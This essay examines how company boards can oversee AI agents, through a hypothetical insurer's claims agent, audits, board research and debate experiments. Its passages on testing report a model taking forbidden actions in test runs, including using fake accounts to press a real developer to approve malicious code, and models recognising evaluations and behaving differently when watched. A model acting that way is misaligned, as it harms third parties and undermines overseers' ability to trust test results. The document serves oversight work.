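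Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) disclosed weak points in its argument, including that models might recognise tests more often than Anthropic believed. Its conclusion relied on a combination of three claims: that the models were unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe unknown misalignment was very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm in most cases. METR's reviewers added a judgement about how far readers could rely on each claim.

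For a director, the reason for a "low" rating affects how long the rating holds. If the risk is low because the safeguards work, the rating may well still hold after a more capable model is released. But if it is low because the present model isn't capable enough to do much harm, the rating no longer holds once capabilities improve, and the board should ask to see it again before each major new model. Management and the reviewers both rated the risk as low, so a board that compared only the ratings would have missed their disagreement about the reason.

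Similarly, in November METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. A board might care more about that finding than about the overall rating, because companies set thresholds to decide when to act.

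METR doesn't criticise everything it reviews. In March, its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found the evidence on an earlier model generally clearly represented, though METR wanted more analysis in places. The reports differ too much for a strict comparison, but verdicts that vary can at least inform readers.

The October review also had limits, which METR disclosed. The reviewers called it relatively lightweight and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they didn't test the models or inspect the monitoring. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part. It made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But even an unused veto makes published reviews less informative, because readers can't be sure a harsher one would have been published.

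METR's access has since improved. In mid-October, Anthropic began giving six METR staff almost the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk team, and it has no veto over what they publish (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*). Anthropic kept the right to redact non-public information, and for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that this material could help other developers. METR could tell readers about the removal. The public has to accept such redactions, but a board that pays for an outside review doesn't, and it should insist on reading the full version.

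An outside reviewer can be useful before reporting anything. Anthropic's first search for break-ins by its models missed a set of test runs that contained a fourth incident. Staff noticed these runs in August while assembling records to share with METR, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. It might have discovered the gap anyway, but people tend to check records again before sharing them with an outsider.

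### New York's hiring audits

Under Local Law 144, which New York City began enforcing in July 2023, employers can use certain automated tools to screen candidates only if an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year and the employer has posted a summary of the results. The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex and ethnic group, relative to the group it selects most often. If the tool passes 30% of men and 24% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. The law sets no minimum ratio, so a tool doesn't fail the audit even if the disparity is large.

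For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for the documents the law requires. They found audit reports from 18 employers, or fewer than 5%, and notices to candidates from 13. The other 373 were not necessarily breaking the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human discretion, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. Some used no such tool, some had probably concluded that a recruiter's involvement took theirs outside the law, and some may have seen a bad result and preferred not to post it. An outsider can't tell these cases apart, which is what the title refers to.

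Enforcement did little to clear this up. New York's state comptroller reported in December 2025 that the responsible city agency had received only two complaints under the law. The agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

The insurer's head of claims could avoid an audit the same way. If company policy requires an audit of every agent that "decides" claims, a manager can have a handler click a button after each recommendation and call the agent an assistant. A board that wants audits should define their scope by what the software can do, such as move money, and have someone other than the agent's owner decide which systems are included.

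### Who chooses the auditor, and who is qualified

Financial auditors have licences, inspectors and rules about which other services they may sell to a client. Most of this is missing for AI. The White House accord that leading AI companies signed in September 2026 calls for outside assessment of their safety controls, but Desai (2026) complains in *Schellman CEO* that it doesn't define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. An assessment firm could agree to a narrow scope and issue a favourable report that customers mistake for an endorsement of the whole system. It might also have helped design the controls it was reviewing.

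AIUC-1 has more structure than that, but some of the same weaknesses. The company seeking the certificate chooses the auditor and decides which of its products count as agents and which to submit. AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, helps clients fix their gaps, runs the tests and issues the certificate. Some companies it has certified also help shape the standard. KPMG announced that it would join the consortium of more than 250 security leaders that helps shape it. AIUC's insurance business may offset some of these weaknesses, because an insurer that pays out when an agent fails has a reason not to certify bad ones. That works only if AIUC, and not a partner, would bear a substantial share of the loss.

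An audit can be worth less to the board when the sponsor picks the auditor. Of the earlier 100 proposals, 10 are unsound. Suppose an auditor refuses a clean opinion to 70% of unsound agents and 5% of sound ones, and the board approves only agents with a clean opinion. About 3.4% of approved agents are then unsound, and the audit is worth $30.5 million before fees. Now suppose each sponsor can try up to three auditors and show the board only a clean opinion. If the auditors' errors are independent, 66% of the unsound agents get one. The unsound share of approvals doubles to 6.8%, and the value of the audits falls to about $17 million, even though each auditor is as good and as honest as before. Real auditors would often see the same evidence and make the same mistakes, so shopping around would usually get fewer unsound agents approved than in this example. The audit committee can prevent most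 of this shopping by hiring the auditor itself and asking about any review that management started and dropped.

Competence is at least as hard to establish. Krywko notes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that no standard exists for a rigorous audit of an advanced AI system. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs expertise matching each role on the development team. He also said that auditors need access to people more than to documents, and that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none. But Chiodo worries that evaluators with a desk and a badge will make friends with the people they should criticise, and the law professor Lilian Edwards calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

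Older forms of assurance have quality problems too. The Journal of Accountancy reports that AICPA's Peer Review Board has issued guidance to help accountants who review other firms' work spot risks in SOC 2 engagements. If auditors need such checks on a well-established product, they will also need them on one announced in October.

Many of the people who argue for assurance also sell it. Desai runs Schellman, an AIUC-1 auditor, so her praise for the new offering and her call for accredited assessors favour her business. PwC rightly lists boards among those who want confidence in AI, but it was launching a product for them at the time. These interests don't make the arguments wrong, and anyone can check Desai's complaint about missing definitions by reading the accord. Claims about how much protection a certificate gives deserve more suspicion, because nobody has published a study comparing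 certified agents with similar uncertified ones.

### When a model suspects a test

Unlike a bridge, an AI model might behave differently when it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, studied a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), AISI reported that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended.

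The figure is worrying, but it doesn't show how much the model's behaviour depended on the suspicion. It also needs to be compared with how often the model suspects a test during real work. If the rates are the same, the suspicion can't make the model behave better in tests than elsewhere. If it suspects a test in 96% of tests and 10% of real tasks, good behaviour in the tests is weak evidence of how it behaves in real tasks.

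There is some direct evidence that models adjust to their audience. Researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, gave models the same tasks while changing who appeared to be asking. Krywko reports that the effects were small on average, but that answers to apparent employees of AI companies tended to be more cautious. Older models' written reasoning sometimes showed that they had recognised the person. Newer models no longer reveal this, according to Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) likewise report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical paper behind AISI's post, that many of the properties that let overseers catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

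Experts can disagree about the same results. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs of an AISI test of hacking ability, the model Mythos 5 took actions that the test did not allow and that affected real people and organisations. In one run, it used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better when Anthropic and AISI investigated. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two organisations disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from the models' awareness of being evaluated. A lay board that received both opinions would have no good way to choose between them.

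The 9 bad runs still support using outside tests. A model that picks up signs of being tested will mostly behave better than it otherwise would, so a failed test is still strong evidence of a problem, though a pass is weaker evidence of safety than it used to be.

For the claims agent, the insurer can avoid much of the difficulty by sampling payments the agent has already made. On Monday, the agent has no information about which of its 600 payments an assessor will pick on Friday. Chiodo recommends something like this, sampling a model's behaviour when it doesn't detect that it is being observed. Steinhardt objects that such sampling doesn't help anyone anticipate new problems. Both are right, which is another reason to release the agent in stages.

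### Proposed remedies

Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of their commercial relationships, published methods and independent review of their work, with accreditation where appropriate. These rules are ordinary in other kinds of auditing and would be fairly easy to copy. She also wants reports to state clearly what the assessor left out, which may be the most useful change for a lay reader.

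In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, the law professor Stavros Gadinis (2026) proposes that an independent body first write a standard for the leading AI developers. A corps of auditors would then verify that they meet it. His model is international accounting, whose professional bodies set up a standards committee in 1973. Gadinis says the committee remained a club for a quarter of a century. It changed after the US Securities and Exchange Commission refused to recognise its rules unless it did. From 2001, the people who wrote the standards worked full-time, gave up their ties to accounting firms and drew salaries from a foundation they didn't control. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the standards.

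This is an encouraging precedent, but independence took 28 years. Accountants also had centuries of practice in measuring profit before they tried to agree on rules for it, and good rules didn't stop some companies from deceiving their auditors. The club reformed because an important user of its work refused to accept it as it was, and large customers, insurers or boards could put similar pressure on AI certifiers by refusing weak certificates.

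In Britain, AISI is working with developers on technical practices that could later inform formal standards, though it isn't seeking to make them compulsory (*Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, 2026). METR had just tried periodic assessment (METR, 2026) when it wrote in a June progress report that, for risks from misalignment, assessing a whole company periodically looks much more promising than assessing one model at its public release. The same reasoning applies to the insurer, whose exposure to fraud can change between launches.

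Until there are better standards, the insurer's audit committee can write its own criteria for the harms it cares about most and hire outsiders qualified to judge them. Checking for doctored repair estimates doesn't require any knowledge of AI. An independent firm of loss adjusters, who assess damage for a living, could choose which claims to check and inspect the cars each quarter. A security tester would need to check whether the agent can reach a second bank account, but the committee would have trouble choosing one because, for now, almost anybody can claim to be qualified.

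## Whether bad news reaches the board and whether boards refuse

Suppose the loss adjusters find that the claims agent is paying for damage that never happened. Their finding helps the insurer only if it reaches somebody who can stop the agent, and that person stops it. If the head of claims files the report and says nothing, the directors may renew the agent's approval in good faith. Limits on the agent and technical experts on the board depend on the same two steps. Somebody has to report a broken limit, an expert director can't judge a problem that nobody mentions, and in both cases somebody still has to act. People who regard sign-off as a ritual doubt that either step happens often.

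### The right to decide and the knowledge to decide

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. The insurer's board has formal authority over the claims agent, but real authority belongs to whoever knows enough to choose.

In their economic model, which they apply to boards and management among others, an executive searches for a good project and the board looks into the options too. Each side learns either everything about the projects or nothing, and more effort makes learning more likely. An informed board picks the project it likes best, whatever the executive recommends. An uninformed board rationally accepts the recommendation, because the executive's favourite is usually worth something to the company, while a project chosen blindly could be a disaster.

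Suppose the board does enough work to understand 10% of proposals, and executives understand 90%. Out of 100 proposals, the board decides 10. Executives decide 81, which is 90% of the rest, and the last 9 don't proceed because nobody knows enough to recommend anything. Executives therefore effectively decide 89% of the projects that go ahead (81 of 91), although the board votes on all of them.

Overload and urgency both move real authority from the board to executives. Aghion and Tirole remark that directors who get involved only when the annual report arrives usually have to accept it. The insurer's directors would be in the same position if they first heard of the claims agent a week before the vote, with the vendor's discount about to expire.

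In this model, closer scrutiny makes executives put less effort into finding good projects if it leads the board to overrule them often. Aghion and Tirole contrast this with cases such as embezzlement, where everyone knows in advance what counts as wrong and closer checking makes people behave better. Paying false claims is more like embezzlement than like a failed search for good projects, so the insurer's directors can check payments without worrying much about discouraging initiative.

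The conclusion that an uninformed board accepts everything also depends on the assumption that the executive's proposals never lose the company money. Aghion and Tirole explain in a footnote that if some do, an uninformed board can still use its vote, as long as the executive has "hard" information, meaning evidence the board can verify. The board refuses any proposal that arrives without evidence ruling out a loss. The inspection of 200 claims is fairly hard evidence, while a vendor's assurance that the agent detects forgeries is soft. Directors who can't judge the agent can still reject a proposal that doesn't include an inspection, if they are willing to.

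### Why a stricter board may hear less

Aghion and Tirole also examined when a subordinate would volunteer information. Suppose an executive has an 80% chance of finding a project that suits them, and gets it if the board stays uninformed. If the board were informed, its choice would have only a 60% chance of suiting the executive too, so the executive does better by keeping quiet. Executives whom the board couldn't overrule wouldn't have this reason to keep quiet.

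*A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2007) models why a chief executive might withhold information from the board. The board both advises and monitors the chief executive. A chief executive who shares information gets better advice, but the board can then monitor more closely. Because an independent board monitors more strictly, the chief executive may tell it less, and shareholders may sometimes be better off with a board that is friendly to management.

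Some invented numbers show how this could work at the insurer. The chief executive knows of a weakness in the claims agent. He or she would gain 10 points from the board's advice and lose 50 if the board blocked the agent. Learning of the weakness would make a friendly board 10 percentage points more likely to block the agent, and a strict board 40 percentage points more likely. The expected loss from telling the friendly board is 5 points, which is less than the 10 gained from its advice. The expected loss from telling the strict board is 20 points, which is more than the gain. The chief executive therefore tells only the friendly board, and the strict board approves an agent it might well have blocked.

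A lay board is at a further disadvantage because it can offer little technical advice, so executives lose almost nothing by not consulting it. An expert director might therefore improve the flow of information by giving executives a reason to talk to the board. Boards can also punish concealment, but few go as far as OpenAI's directors, who cited a lack of candour when they dismissed their chief executive in 2023.

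There is evidence that adding independent directors can make companies more open. In 2003, the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq issued rules requiring most listed companies to have a majority of independent directors. Armstrong, Core and Guay (2014), in *Do Independent Directors Cause Improvements in Firm Transparency?*, used these rules to study 1,849 companies. A typical rise of 18 percentage points in the share of independent directors reduced information asymmetry by roughly 6%. They measured this from the gap between the prices at which traders buy and sell a share, which widens when traders fear that others know more. Managers also published forecasts more often. Some of the improvement came before companies complied, perhaps because executives opened up to attract good directors.

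However, forecasts became less precise after the change at companies where managers were probably well entrenched. All these measures also concern what investors know, and a company could easily publish more forecasts while telling its directors less about one troubled project. The study makes it less likely that Adams and Ferreira's worry holds in general, but does not show whether it applies to the claims agent.

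### What eleven companies' minutes record

Minutes are the most direct evidence on whether boards refuse, and outsiders rarely see them. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach (2013), in *What do boards really do?*, obtained complete minutes from 11 companies in which the Israeli government held a large stake, covering one year per company between 2007 and 2009. Their 2011 working paper describes 155 board meetings and 247 committee meetings, with 2,459 decisions and updates in total.

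Boards voted against management in only 0.9% of decisions. Including votes that went only partly management's way, the figure was about 2.5%. It was 1% on business matters and 4.5% on personnel and benefits. In 99% of cases, directors were presented with only one option.

Directors asked questions more often than they refused. On average, boards requested further information or an update on 8% of issues, with a range of 1% to 21% across companies. They took the initiative, for example by revising the details of a lease, on 8.1%. In 63% of meetings, the board did at least one of these things or departed from the chief executive's proposal. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach call such boards "active monitors", which is a fair description of most meetings but overstates how active boards were on most decisions.

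If 10% of the proposals before these boards were unsound, a refusal rate of 2.5% means the boards stopped at most a quarter of the unsound ones. At the 1% rate for business matters, they stopped at most a tenth. But executives may already have dropped their worst ideas for fear of the board. If only 1% of the proposals that reached the boards were unsound, the boards could have stopped all of them.

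Several episodes in the minutes reveal more than the averages do. Two companies asked their boards to approve expensive early retirement plans. One chief executive gave a single total without explaining the assumptions behind it, and the board approved the plan almost immediately. The other gave detailed costs, but the directors still asked who would qualify and which professions the company would recruit from. They approved the plan at the next meeting, after getting the answers. Both votes count as agreement with management, though only the second board had checked its plan in much detail.

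Two other boards thought the annual budget was far too big. One made the chief executive prepare a smaller budget. The other gave in after its chief executive said that interference in the budget came close to a vote of no confidence. An executive could use the same tactic to defend a claims agent.

The operating figures at one company grew so poor that the chief executive stopped reporting them to the board. After many months the directors agreed privately that they wanted someone else in the job, and some of them told the chief executive so. The company announced only that its chief executive had accepted a job elsewhere. Missing reports can therefore be a warning, and the insurer's directors should ask why if a figure they used to see disappears.

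At another company, the chief executive chose a new strategic partner and told the board afterwards. Two meetings later, the directors voted only on the legal papers. By contrast, one board spent two meetings on which employees should get company cars, and wrote a new policy. Anyone can have an opinion about cars. A board might similarly spend longer on what name the claims agent should use than on how it detects forged estimates.

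Directors don't always want more choice. When the parties to one company's accounts disagreed about some important assumptions, they asked the board to choose between two sets. The directors refused and told the parties to agree. They chose only after several months, when they had no alternative left. A lay board given two conflicting expert opinions on an AI agent might well do the same.

These companies are an unusual sample. Ministers appointed the directors, who earned between $185 and $350 a meeting. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach expect directors with larger financial incentives to be more active. The minutes also leave out conversations outside the meetings, and directors who had argued against a proposal often voted with the majority. Still, interview studies of large listed companies describe similar habits.

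Some directors who hear bad news resign instead of voicing opposition. In *The Dark Side of Outside Directors*, Stulz describes research with two colleagues on whether outside directors leave when their companies most need them, and considers such departures an economically significant cost of independent boards.

### When information is expensive

Studies of outside directors have the same selection problem as studies of expert directors, as Adams, Hermalin and Weisbach warn in a survey of the research. For example, a struggling company might appoint outsiders because it is struggling.

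Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2010), in *When are outside directors effective?*, reduced this problem by studying companies that new regulations had forced to add outside directors. Performance improved where outsiders could easily learn about the company and worsened where this was hard.

An early draft from 2007 describes the method, though its figures may differ from the published ones. The researchers judged how hard a company was to understand by how many stock analysts followed it, how far their forecasts missed, and how much they disagreed. An increase of one standard deviation in the share of outside directors lowered the return on assets by 2.2 percentage points in companies that were hard to understand and raised it by 1.6 points in those that were easy to understand. On average, adding outsiders made no difference.

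This supports the idea that directors need information as well as independence. However, the outsiders in the study were not necessarily lay directors. A retired insurance executive with no ties to the company would count as an outsider. The measures also describe whole companies, while the insurer's board has to understand one agent. Even an ordinary insurer might use an agent that is very hard to understand.

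How hard it is for directors to get information about an agent also depends partly on the company's choices. The insurer can make its claims agent much easier for directors to judge by paying for inspections, but it has no equally simple check for an agent that manages passwords. If Duchin and colleagues' result carries over, the same lay board could be helpful in overseeing the claims agent and harmful in overseeing the password agent.

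Audit committee members seem to notice the problem. A 2009 article summarised by NC State reports that they felt least effective in areas including information technology and fraud risk, and found the information they received in those areas lacking. The article is old, but the claims agent raises both kinds of risk.

### Substance and ceremony in audit committees

Beasley and colleagues (2009), in *The Audit Committee Oversight Process*, interviewed 42 audit committee members at US public companies about six areas of their work. Many tried to monitor financial reporting effectively and avoided joining committees they thought were ceremonial, but the interviews contained signs of both substantive oversight and ceremony. Members' reluctance to join ceremonial committees suggests that such committees exist and that insiders can recognise them. However, people describing their own work have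 an obvious reason to present themselves as effective.

Gendron and Bédard (2006), in *On the constitution of audit committee effectiveness*, studied how people who attend audit committee meetings come to regard the committee as effective. They can believe this even when the committee fails to catch a problem. If the insurer's committee asks sharp questions, meets the auditors privately and finishes on time, everyone may leave sincerely believing they did their job, while the doctored estimates continue.

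Committees may also neglect how bad news reaches them. *How U.S. audit committees oversee internal control over financial reporting*, a 2021 survey of committee members, found that they spent the most time on monitoring and the general control environment, and the least on information and communication and on controls over revenue. If the insurer's committee has the same habits, it may review a summary of the agent's errors every quarter without ever asking who decides what the summary includes.

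Boivie and colleagues are more pessimistic. In *Are Boards Designed to Fail?* (2016), a review of research on boards, they argue that directors of large companies face so many obstacles to getting, understanding and sharing information that effective continuous monitoring is implausible. Directors are busy and meet rarely, and the companies are complicated.

This is a strong argument against expecting the insurer's board to watch the claims agent, but approving the agent requires much less than continuous monitoring. The board needs a few reliable facts before it votes and prompt notice of a small number of serious events afterwards. The Israeli minutes also suggest that boards are not all equally ineffective, since a board that asks for more information on 21% of issues behaves very differently from one that asks on 1%, even though both rely mostly on part-time directors.

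### From the agent's log to the boardroom

Software can record all 600 of the claims agent's daily payments, but a mistaken payment, such as one on a forged estimate, looks like any other in the log. The mistake reaches the board only if a person or another system detects it, somebody records it, somebody classes it as serious, and an executive passes it on. If each of these four steps works 80% of the time, the board hears about 41% of serious faults.

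Classifying faults is a step that's easy to abuse. Suppose the insurer's rule requires staff to tell the audit committee about any incident costing more than $10,000, and one garage submits 40 false estimates of $3,000 each. If staff record these as one fraud, the committee hears about a $120,000 loss, but if they record 40 separate errors, each stays below the threshold. The rule should therefore add up losses that share a cause, and somebody who doesn't work for the head of claims should decide which losses do.

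A reporting threshold also has to keep minor errors from reaching the committee one by one. If the agent makes 12 wrong payments a day and each one is reported, the committee will receive 1,080 reports in ninety days and soon stop reading them. The insurer could instead immediately report any payment above the cap, any use of a tool outside the approved list, and any group of related errors above a set total. It could combine less serious errors into a quarterly figure.

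Surveys reveal little about how well this works in practice. In the IBM survey that Gibson reports, the eight in ten executives who reported an AI incident were counting any that reached their "board or C-suite", so an incident that the technology chief heard about and never mentioned to a director would count. The survey also doesn't give the number of incidents that went no further than the team that caused them, so it can't show what share of serious incidents reaches a board.

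Only 32% of the executives expected that managing more independent agents by 2027 would require defined thresholds for escalating to a human, and 30% expected it to require real-time monitoring and audit trails. Some of the others may already have these things, but most probably don't. Only 21% continuously monitored the risk from other companies' AI, so if the vendor's agent failed at a rival insurer, news of it might arrive late or never.

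Companies may not know which agents they have. In a separate study of 2,000 senior technology executives, IBM (2026) found that two-thirds of chief information and technology officers were accountable for AI systems they didn't fully control, and 70% of respondents said teams were deploying AI faster than the IT department could track. A team that sets up an agent without telling IT is unlikely to file an incident report about it.

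### Routes around management

A board that gets all its news from executives hears only what they choose to pass on. Internal auditors offer another route if they can read the agent's log themselves and report directly to the audit committee. In the four-step example, staff record 64% of serious faults, and the board hears of 41%. If internal auditors report half of the recorded faults that would otherwise not reach the board, it hears of about 52%.

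A formal reporting line is not enough if the finance chief sets the head of internal audit's pay and can dismiss them, because the auditor will then hesitate to embarrass the finance chief's colleagues. The committee should control both pay and dismissal. It should also meet the auditor regularly without executives present. On the Israeli boards and committees, by contrast, chief executives attended virtually every meeting.

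*Audit committee effectiveness*, a 2007 case study, found that informal networks among the people around an audit committee also affected its influence. The researchers spoke to the committee's chair, the internal and external auditors, and senior managers. An auditor who can phone the chair may raise a doubt too vague for a formal report. But such calls leave little trace, so outsiders will find it hard to tell a well-connected committee from a passive one.

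Whistleblowers can report faults that were never logged. In the example, staff notice another 16% of serious faults but don't record them. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires the audit committees of US listed companies to have a procedure for employees to complain confidentially and anonymously about accounting and auditing. A claims handler who thinks the agent is turning away honest customers may not see this as an accounting matter. The insurer's committee could widen the procedure to cover AI agents and open it to garages and the vendor's engineers.

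Automation reduces the number of people who could use the reporting route, though. If the agent replaces 30 handlers, there are 30 fewer people who see claims every day and might notice that one garage's photographs all show the same dent. No reporting route helps with the 20% of faults that nobody notices. The insurer can find those only by inspecting claims at random.

Another route may also make executives more candid. In the earlier example with the strict board, the chief executive came out 10 points ahead by hiding the weakness. Suppose the board would dismiss a chief executive it caught hiding something, and that person would lose 100 points. Hiding the weakness would then leave the chief executive worse off if the chance of discovery exceeded 10%. Internal audit could therefore help even if it found little, as long as executives thought it might catch them.

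Jørgensen and Heide (2026), in *How AI could raise the standard of corporate governance*, point out that boards have historically depended on management to decide what information they receive, and argue that AI tools could narrow the resulting information gap. Jørgensen works for Board Intelligence, which sells software to boards. A tool that reads only the board papers might find contradictions in them, but it can't recover a failed trial that management left out. It would be much more useful with direct access to the payment records. Many boards are far from that point. According to a Deloitte survey that Jørgensen and Heide cite, nearly half of US public companies have yet to formally enable or standardise the use of AI in board work.

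### Records that would settle the matter

Researchers could measure escalation directly by taking a random sample of a company's raw records, such as the claims agent's payments, and having outside specialists identify the serious faults. They would then count how many of these faults appeared in board papers, and how many days later. If the directors heard about 25 of 30 serious faults within a month, the insurer's reporting would be working well. If they heard about only three, training the board better would be of limited use.

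To learn whether boards refuse the right things, researchers would need the first draft of each proposal, the version that management submitted and the version that the board approved. They would also need the reason for each change, and an assessment of the proposal by reviewers who didn't know what the board had decided. Amendments are especially useful evidence because boards probably make them more often than they refuse, but they should count in the board's favour only if the reviewers think the new version is better. An amendment that cut the claims agent's cap to $2,000 until the inspections are complete might count, but a request for a clearer slide would not.

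Such a study would have to be large. At the Israeli rate, 2,000 proposals would produce about 50 full or partial refusals. If 200 of the proposals were unsound, and boards refused 14 of those and 36 of the 1,800 sound ones, chance alone would produce a gap that wide less than one time in a thousand. With only 400 proposals, similar rates would mean about 3 refusals among 40 unsound proposals and 7 among 360 sound ones, a gap that chance would produce about 7% of the time. If a typical company put 20 AI proposals a year to its board, researchers would need a year of records from about 100 companies to collect 2,000 proposals.

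Few companies would volunteer drafts that show their directors missing something. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach got board minutes because a government authority that oversaw the companies cooperated, and they had to keep the companies' names secret. A financial regulator such as APRA, which has already examined how large institutions use AI, would be well placed to collect the drafts and logs on similar terms.

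## Whether lay people can judge a technical case

Suppose the loss adjusters' report does reach the insurer's directors. The adjusters believe the claims agent is paying on doctored repair estimates. The head of claims replies that garages had already repaired the cars by the time the adjusters arrived. The directors can't settle this by examining the agent, so they have to decide whom to believe.

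In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asked whether a novice can make such a choice on reasonable grounds. Another philosopher, John Hardwig, had called a layperson's reliance on an expert necessarily blind. Goldman thought this too pessimistic, though he admitted that novices are often in a difficult position. He discussed five kinds of evidence they could use: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials, signs of bias, and track records.

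### Whom to believe

Goldman calls a statement in an expert's argument esoteric if a novice can't check it. Most directors can't check whether the model recognises altered photographs, but they can find out whether anyone has compared the photographs with the cars.

A novice who watches two experts argue can also notice whose points go unanswered. If the adjusters answer every objection and the head of claims never explains the missing damage, the adjusters probably know more. Goldman warns that quick, smooth answers are a poor sign of knowledge, because a well-coached witness can give them too. If only the head of claims speaks, the directors can't make this comparison, and an argument with a fatal flaw will sound much like a good one if nobody in the room knows the flaw.

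Agreement from more experts helps only if they might have disagreed. Suppose the directors think the agent is as likely to be flawed as sound, and they consult an expert who approves 80% of sound agents and 20% of flawed ones. If the expert approves, the chance that the agent is sound rises to 80%. If another expert with the same record runs separate tests and also approves, it rises to 94%. But if the second expert endorses whatever the first one reports, it stays at 80%. Goldman shows that agreement also adds nothing when the second expert sometimes disagrees but is as likely to go along with a mistake as with a correct finding.

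At the insurer, the head of claims, the technology team and the risk officer might all endorse the agent because of the same vendor test report. The directors would be hearing one opinion three times. Coady's *When experts disagree* objects that Goldman's principle about non-independent experts isn't true in general and that the formal argument for it relies on an illegitimate assumption. The principle is still useful in practice, because a director can ask each endorser what they tested themselves.

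Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement, since a degree or licence records other experts' judgement that the holder is competent. Credentials give the directors some help in judging loss adjusters, who belong to an established profession, but less in judging AI assessors, who have few agreed qualifications. A head of claims who has worked in the field for thirty years may have no experience of language models.

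Bias is often easier for an outsider to detect. Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of nonprofit-sponsored reports reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The insurer's directors can ask whether the head of claims has a bonus that depends on the agent's savings, and whether the adjusters hope to sell more inspections. If the head of claims would recommend the agent whether or not it was sound, the directors learn nothing from the recommendation and still need to hear from somebody with less at stake.

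Goldman thought track records might be a novice's best evidence. Few people can predict an eclipse, but anyone in the right place on the day can see whether the astronomer was right. Similarly, directors can't evaluate a forecast that fewer than 1% of the agent's payments will be wrong, but six months later they can read the inspection results. The board could ask every executive who proposes an agent for two or three such forecasts, and record how they turned out. This works even if only management speaks at the meeting, provided somebody else measures the results. But the board will have no record to consult at first, and success with a chatbot is only modest evidence about an agent that moves money.

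### Experiments with lay judges

Researchers who study how people might supervise very capable AI have experimented with debate, in which two AI models argue for opposing answers and a less informed judge picks one. They hope that true claims are easier to defend than false ones. When the judges are lay people, these experiments are fairly similar to the insurer's problem.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, asked judges questions about science-fiction stories that the models could read and the judges couldn't. Some judges read a three-round debate, and others heard from a single model, which argued for the wrong answer half the time. A tool marked genuine quotations from the story. Judges who read a debate were right 88% of the time, almost as often as people in earlier research who could read the stories (89%). Judges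 who could question the debaters did no better than those who only read the transcript, so an informed opponent may help a board more than a longer question session.

Later studies dropped the hidden story and found smaller gains. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, asked 192 people about law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Everyone could question an AI model and knew that it was usually but not always right. Half of the participants first read its arguments for both answers. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested claims about COVID-19 on people who accepted the scientific consensus and people who were sceptical of it.

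Carro, Mester and colleagues recruited 507 people for *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) and chose ten scientific and technological subjects that few of them would know well. They arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed.

| Study | Subject | Accuracy before and after one AI adviser | Accuracy before and after hearing both sides |
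|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | Stories the judges couldn't read | 60% → 78% | 60% → 88% |
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | COVID-19 | 63% → 59%, when the adviser contradicted the judge's belief | 63% → 70% |
| Recchia and colleagues | Law, medicine and Lojban | 55% → 69% | 55% → 73% |
| Carro and colleagues | Little-known science and technology | 51% → 49% | 41% → 58% |

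The rows aren't directly comparable because the questions and advisers differ. The adviser in Recchia and colleagues' study was right 75% of the time, so people would have done better on average by always accepting its answer. Reading both sides gave no clear overall advantage, but it made people more accurate on the questions the adviser got wrong, which matter most for oversight. The models in that study were far weaker than today's.

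Debate seems to help most when the debaters have evidence that the judge lacks. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reviews earlier experiments in which debate's advantage weakened once judges could read the passage under debate themselves. Debate may therefore have helped more by showing judges evidence they lacked than by improving reasoning about evidence everyone could see. This is fairly encouraging for the insurer, whose directors mainly lack evidence, such as failed trials and the state of the damaged cars.

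Good presentation can also help a false case. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people judged debates about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used a manipulative style, such as jargon, padding or logical fallacies. This moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether or not it was accusing the right person. Only 30% of participants identified the side that had used it. The researchers kept only debates in which the style had swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary padding probably matters less.

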